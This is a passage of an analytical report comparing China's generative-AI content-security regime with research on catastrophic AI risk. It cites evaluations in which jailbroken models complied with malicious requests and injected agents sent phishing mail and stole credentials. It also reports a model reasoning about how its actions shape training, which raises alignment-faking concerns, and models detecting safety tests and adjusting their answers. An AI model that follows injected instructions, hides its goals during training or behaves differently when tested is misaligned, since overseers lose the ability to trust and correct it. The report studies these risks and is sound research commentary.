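Any company with millions of users would need to do some of this work even without the rules on generative AI. The table is a judgement about each kind of work, based on the duties in the rules and on what Zhipu and MiniMax say they do.

| Work | Would a consumer AI company do it anyway? | What Chinese regulation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for sexual content, violence and fraud | Yes | A duty to report illegal content to the authorities |
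| Handling complaints | Yes | A required channel and a stated time limit |
| Attacking its own model to find weaknesses | Yes | Question banks that cover all 31 risks |
| Checking for copyright problems | Yes | A named person in charge of intellectual property in training data |
| Labelling AI-made content | Partly | Both visible and hidden labels |
| Maintaining political keywords and questions | Very little | Nearly all of the work |
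| Annotating answers about China's politics and history | Some, for accuracy | The official position as the test of a good answer |
| Registering and dealing with the CAC | No | All of the work |

MiniMax provides the best evidence for the upper half of the table, because it earned about 73% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China. Pressure from foreign customers, courts and app stores means it would need moderators even if it had no Chinese users. Apple removed an earlier version of its Talkie app from the App Store in some places for about two months from December 2024. Apple gave no reason, but MiniMax adjusted the app's features to manage risk better before it returned. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California over videos of their characters made with its Hailuo AI service. MiniMax now includes app-store rules in its internal reviews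 and has revised its guidelines on vulgar and infringing content.

The lower half of the table is much harder to explain without the regulation. Zhipu says it follows the Interim Measures, and its annotation rules share the phrase "core socialist values" with Article 4. Ordinary commercial pressure wouldn't produce such a rule in a company that mainly sells models to other businesses. But some of Zhipu's largest customers are public bodies and state-owned companies, which would probably want politically safe answers even if the CAC didn't require them.

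The written rules don't fully explain the amount of work either. Zhipu may have used so many more keywords than the minimum because officials expect more than the standard requires, or because the company is liable for every answer and can't be sure where the limits are. The company that failed its first review without learning exactly why would have had a similar reason to do more than necessary. In either case regulation is still the cause, but more because of how officials apply the rules than because of the thresholds in the text.

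Without the 2023 generative AI measures, ByteDance would still have had thousands of moderators and could have assigned some of them to Doubao. But earlier internet regulation partly explains the size of that workforce, because ByteDance had promised to hire many of those moderators after regulators closed one of its apps. The 2023 measures probably made the biggest difference to start-ups, which, unlike the platform companies, had no review staff to reassign and had to find some before they could open a chatbot to the public.

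## How content security compares with catastrophic-risk research

Content security is about what a chatbot tells its users, while catastrophic-risk research is more about how a model could help someone cause great harm, or what it might do itself as an agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision). The table compares the duties in TC260's 2025 standard with the aims of the labs and institutes that study catastrophic risk.

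| | Content security | Catastrophic-risk research |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Forbidden, discriminatory or infringing output | Weapons that kill on a large scale, major cyberattacks, loss of human control |
| Object of the test | Training data and answers to set questions | The model's abilities, and its behaviour as an agent |
| Timing | Before public launch and after important updates | Ideally also during training and before internal use |
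| Failure tolerated | Up to 10% of sampled answers | None beyond a set level of danger, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop |
| Who checks | The company, then provincial and national officials | Mostly the company, sometimes an outside institute |

The hardest difference to bridge is how much failure each field can tolerate. A bad answer about history does limited harm, and the company can correct the model afterwards, but one set of working instructions for a pathogen might be enough to cause a disaster. The standard's refusal test requires a model to decline 95% of the questions it should refuse. If each attempt were independent, someone who asked such a model 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

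Researchers therefore also measure whether a model has the dangerous ability at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that company policies on catastrophic risk rely on thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons or replicating without human help.

A model can be dangerous before the public has access to it, but the Chinese review doesn't cover internal research. Western labs also have gaps in how they assess this risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, advises OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company.

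### Tools that serve both purposes

A pipeline that removes separatist material from training data can also remove dangerous virology papers, once someone with the right training has identified them. Refusal training and classifiers are just as easy to adapt. The lab can keep its software and much of its annotation process, but it needs scientists to make the judgments that content security leaves to editors who know the official line.

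Zhipu (Z.ai) used these tools to address a cyber risk when it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, a delay that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes to cybersecurity risk. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. These measures would be familiar to a content-security team, but only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights.

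Refusals that satisfy Chinese officials may not stop a determined attacker. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. These results suggest that training had shaped the DeepSeek models' political answers without making the models hard to misuse.

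CAISI isn't neutral, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Even so, the gap is very wide, possibly because the Chinese standard sets quotas of test questions by subject, not by method of attack. A lab can therefore fill its question bank with plain questions and never try a jailbreak.

### Behaviour that set questions miss

CAISI also tested how often the models, working as agents, abandoned the user's task to follow malicious instructions it had planted. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to do so as those built on the American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

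NIST's announcement gives this ratio without the underlying rates, so it doesn't show how often either group failed. The ratio also comes from older models and may not hold for DeepSeek V4, which CAISI has since evaluated and NIST calls the most capable Chinese model it has tested. Chinese providers must watch for prompt injection of this kind, but a model's score depends on the content of its answers, so an agent could pass with polite, lawful replies and still hand over a password.

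Deception is even harder to test with a list of questions. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that its actions might feed into training and so shape future models. They noticed this while reading transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems. In some cases the model reasoned that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later.

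In these examples the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals for later. They don't say how often the model reasons this way, and the reasoning isn't evidence that GLM-5.3 has bad goals. A reviewer who scored only the model's final answers against the 31 risks would have had no reason to notice it.

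Some models also recognise tests. Neo Research put several Chinese models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of how often a model recognises the test and adjusts its responses. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 17%, which the researchers attributed to weaker reasoning. This is a smaller problem for content security, because users ask many of the same political questions as officials do, and the company can monitor the answers. Catastrophic-risk researchers can't safely wait for a real opportunity to see whether a model will escape.

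### Long-term risks in TC260's texts

In the general provisions of its 2024 technical document, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But TC260 attached no test to this passage. The assessment chapter covers only training data, generated answers and refusals. Instructions for making a weapon might count as one of the 31 risks, for example as promotion of terrorism, but providers didn't have to find out whether their models could write them.

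The 2025 national standard omits the passage, and nothing in its list of risks replaces it. TC260 may have dropped the passage because it now pairs requirements with an evaluation method and an expected result, and an assessor can't easily check whether a company has paid "close attention". TC260 may also have wanted to deal with the subject elsewhere, since by then it had published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework.

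The second version, Framework 2.0, dates from September 2025 and covers catastrophic risks in much more detail. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that it covers the danger that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework recommends keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. To address loss of control, it calls for humans to keep the final decision and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Its only remedy for flaws that spread from open models is stronger assessment, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

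Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025). Someone of the same name helped draft the 2025 standard, which omits the passage. If this is the same person, at least one drafter takes the subject seriously, and the omission looks more like a division of labour than a loss of interest.

Framework 2.0 isn't binding, though, and companies can launch a chatbot without meeting it. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into technical standards faster than the United States would. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer also note that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they doubt this will change.

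The government's work in 2026 gives mixed evidence of its attention to catastrophic risk. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Beijing released another updated risk framework in September, while rejecting an American proposal to slow frontier development. According to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), the government is also turning its principles on human control into rules for AI agents, to keep decisions with the user. But in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) describes a state-led safety benchmark that is meant to address ordinary product faults, namely data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

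### The December 2024 pledge

The first seventeen companies to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent and a ByteDance subsidiary, but not Moonshot. Each company promised to name a leader responsible for safety and security, set up specialised teams to assess risks, and have experts attack its models before release. The last of the six commitments is to research frontier risks, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents.

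Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment sees the pledge as a sign of convergence with the West. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), he compares it with the commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier lab that had signed those commitments at the time. Some of the wording is identical, but only the Seoul text commits companies to setting red lines for dangerous abilities and saying what they will do if a model reaches them.

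Singer still thinks the pledge could matter, because a think tank under the industry ministry announced it and the same alliance has influenced regulation before. The alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project is wary of this reading. He notes that 10 of the 17 signatories contributed to the 2025 standard, which lists violations of core socialist values first among the risks. He thinks the signatories probably understood "safety" in the pledge the same way, with the regime's political security first. He also asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave stock praise of government policy, while Alibaba's named some programmes and added official talking points.

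These answers show that political training works, but not what the companies meant when they signed the pledge. The pledge mentions neither socialist values nor weapons of mass destruction. A company could fulfill most of it by renaming its content-security team, or by hiring people to study whether agents can escape control.

The companies' later actions are a better guide, but the record is limited. In July 2025 the think tank and several research bodies presented an expanded version of the pledge at a conference in Shanghai, with more on frontier risks and international cooperation. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from the second version and adds that no Chinese company had fulfilled the Seoul commitments it signed. Defenders of the pledge reply that the second version was a plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a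 chance to sign. They also say that DeepSeek and others had reported that month on how they were carrying out the first.

The reply reasonably explains DeepSeek's absence, but not why METR's December 2025 list of 12 companies with published frontier safety policies includes none from mainland China. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to publish a full safety framework.

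### Who tests for catastrophic risks in China

The most detailed public tests come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also helped draft TC260's 2024 document. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion. For each threat, the laboratory considers where someone might deploy the model, who or what would cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible. It then compares the results with a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk.

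No model crossed a red line, though some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception. DIGITIMES highlighted the warning about self-replication and singled out two DeepSeek models. A yellow result calls for stronger precautions, but it does not show that a model has copied itself onto other people's machines.

The update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), uses harder cyberattack scenarios and tests whether one language model can persuade another. It reassesses five of the areas, leaving out collusion as well as biological and chemical risks.

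China has no official body that must run such tests before a launch. The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it mainly represents China abroad and doesn't test models itself. Some of its members do test models, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They test for risks ranging from harm to the national image to help with dangerous chemicals, but the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

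Even less is public about the companies' own tests. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news, cited a single anonymous source who said DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills. DeepSeek disclosed no results and didn't identify the models. If the report is true, DeepSeek does more testing than its publications suggest, but outsiders can't judge how good the tests are.

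### Whether content work displaces other safety work

Critics of the Chinese system argue that content security takes staff who could otherwise work on catastrophic risk. This is plausible for the engineers who retrain a model after it fails a test, since they have many of the skills needed for alignment research. It is less plausible for moderators and keyword editors, who couldn't easily switch to testing a model for deception. The effect would probably be strongest at a start-up with few training engineers and a launch waiting on official approval.

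The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to evidence of displacement. Its reviewers told Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to move beyond "passive deference to regulation" and do proactive safety research. The grades in three of the index's six areas show where each company is weakest.

| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | D+ |
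| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D- | D+ | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms and worse on risk assessment, as one would expect if regulation had pushed their effort towards content. But xAI, in America, and Mistral, in France, also failed on existential safety, so labs can neglect the subject without pressure from Chinese regulators. The "current harms" category also covers more than content, including privacy and military use, and the grades depend partly on what companies disclose. Zhipu answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

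None of this shows that a lab moved researchers from catastrophic risk to content security, or turned down a project because it was short of staff. Showing either would require team budgets or staffing records from before and after August 2023, which no Chinese lab has published.

Western labs show that a company can work on both ordinary harms and catastrophic risks. OpenAI reports regularly on malicious uses of its products and faces lawsuits over users' suicides, so it needs people to deal with ordinary harms. It also has the highest score for risk assessment in the index. Alibaba has a similar structure on paper, with a safety team for its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. However, the western labs don't have to pass a political test before each launch, and the largest have far more money than a Chinese start-up.

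### Whether regulators could reuse the system

Others think the content rules make it easier for China to regulate catastrophic risks. Chinese officials already make companies filter their data, test models against 31 risks and submit to direct questioning. Requiring the same companies to publish a safety policy and test whether their models help with biological weapons would be much less demanding. California, New York and the European Union have adopted lighter rules of this kind. China's leaders also have a stated reason to act, since the 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics.

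This argument is strong on enforcement, since the CAC can delay a launch or take down a service, and companies have learned to keep records and prepare for tests. It is weaker on expertise. An official who asks a model about Taiwan can compare its response with the approved answer, but has no such reference for judging whether a model is hiding its intentions. The CAC would need help from institutions such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Sheehan and Singer judge that China's evaluation of frontier risks lags behind America's.

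A lack of political will is the larger obstacle. Singer and colleagues write that the leadership's immediate priority is to promote AI for economic growth, and strict tests for catastrophic risk could slow the companies it relies on. The government already accepts delays from the content rules, which supporters of such tests can cite as a precedent, but those rules protect the party's control of information, for which it has long been willing to make sacrifices.

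The system may also give companies a reason to keep quiet about risks. DIGITIMES reports that Chinese firms avoid publicising them because regulators and investors are harder to win over when a model looks risky. A lab that found a dangerous ability might therefore fix the problem privately, or stop looking for such abilities. Zhipu was an exception when it publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the GLM-5.3 weights. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab doing so. The announcement also helped promote GLM-5.3, because Zhipu was claiming at the time that the model rivalled Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence.
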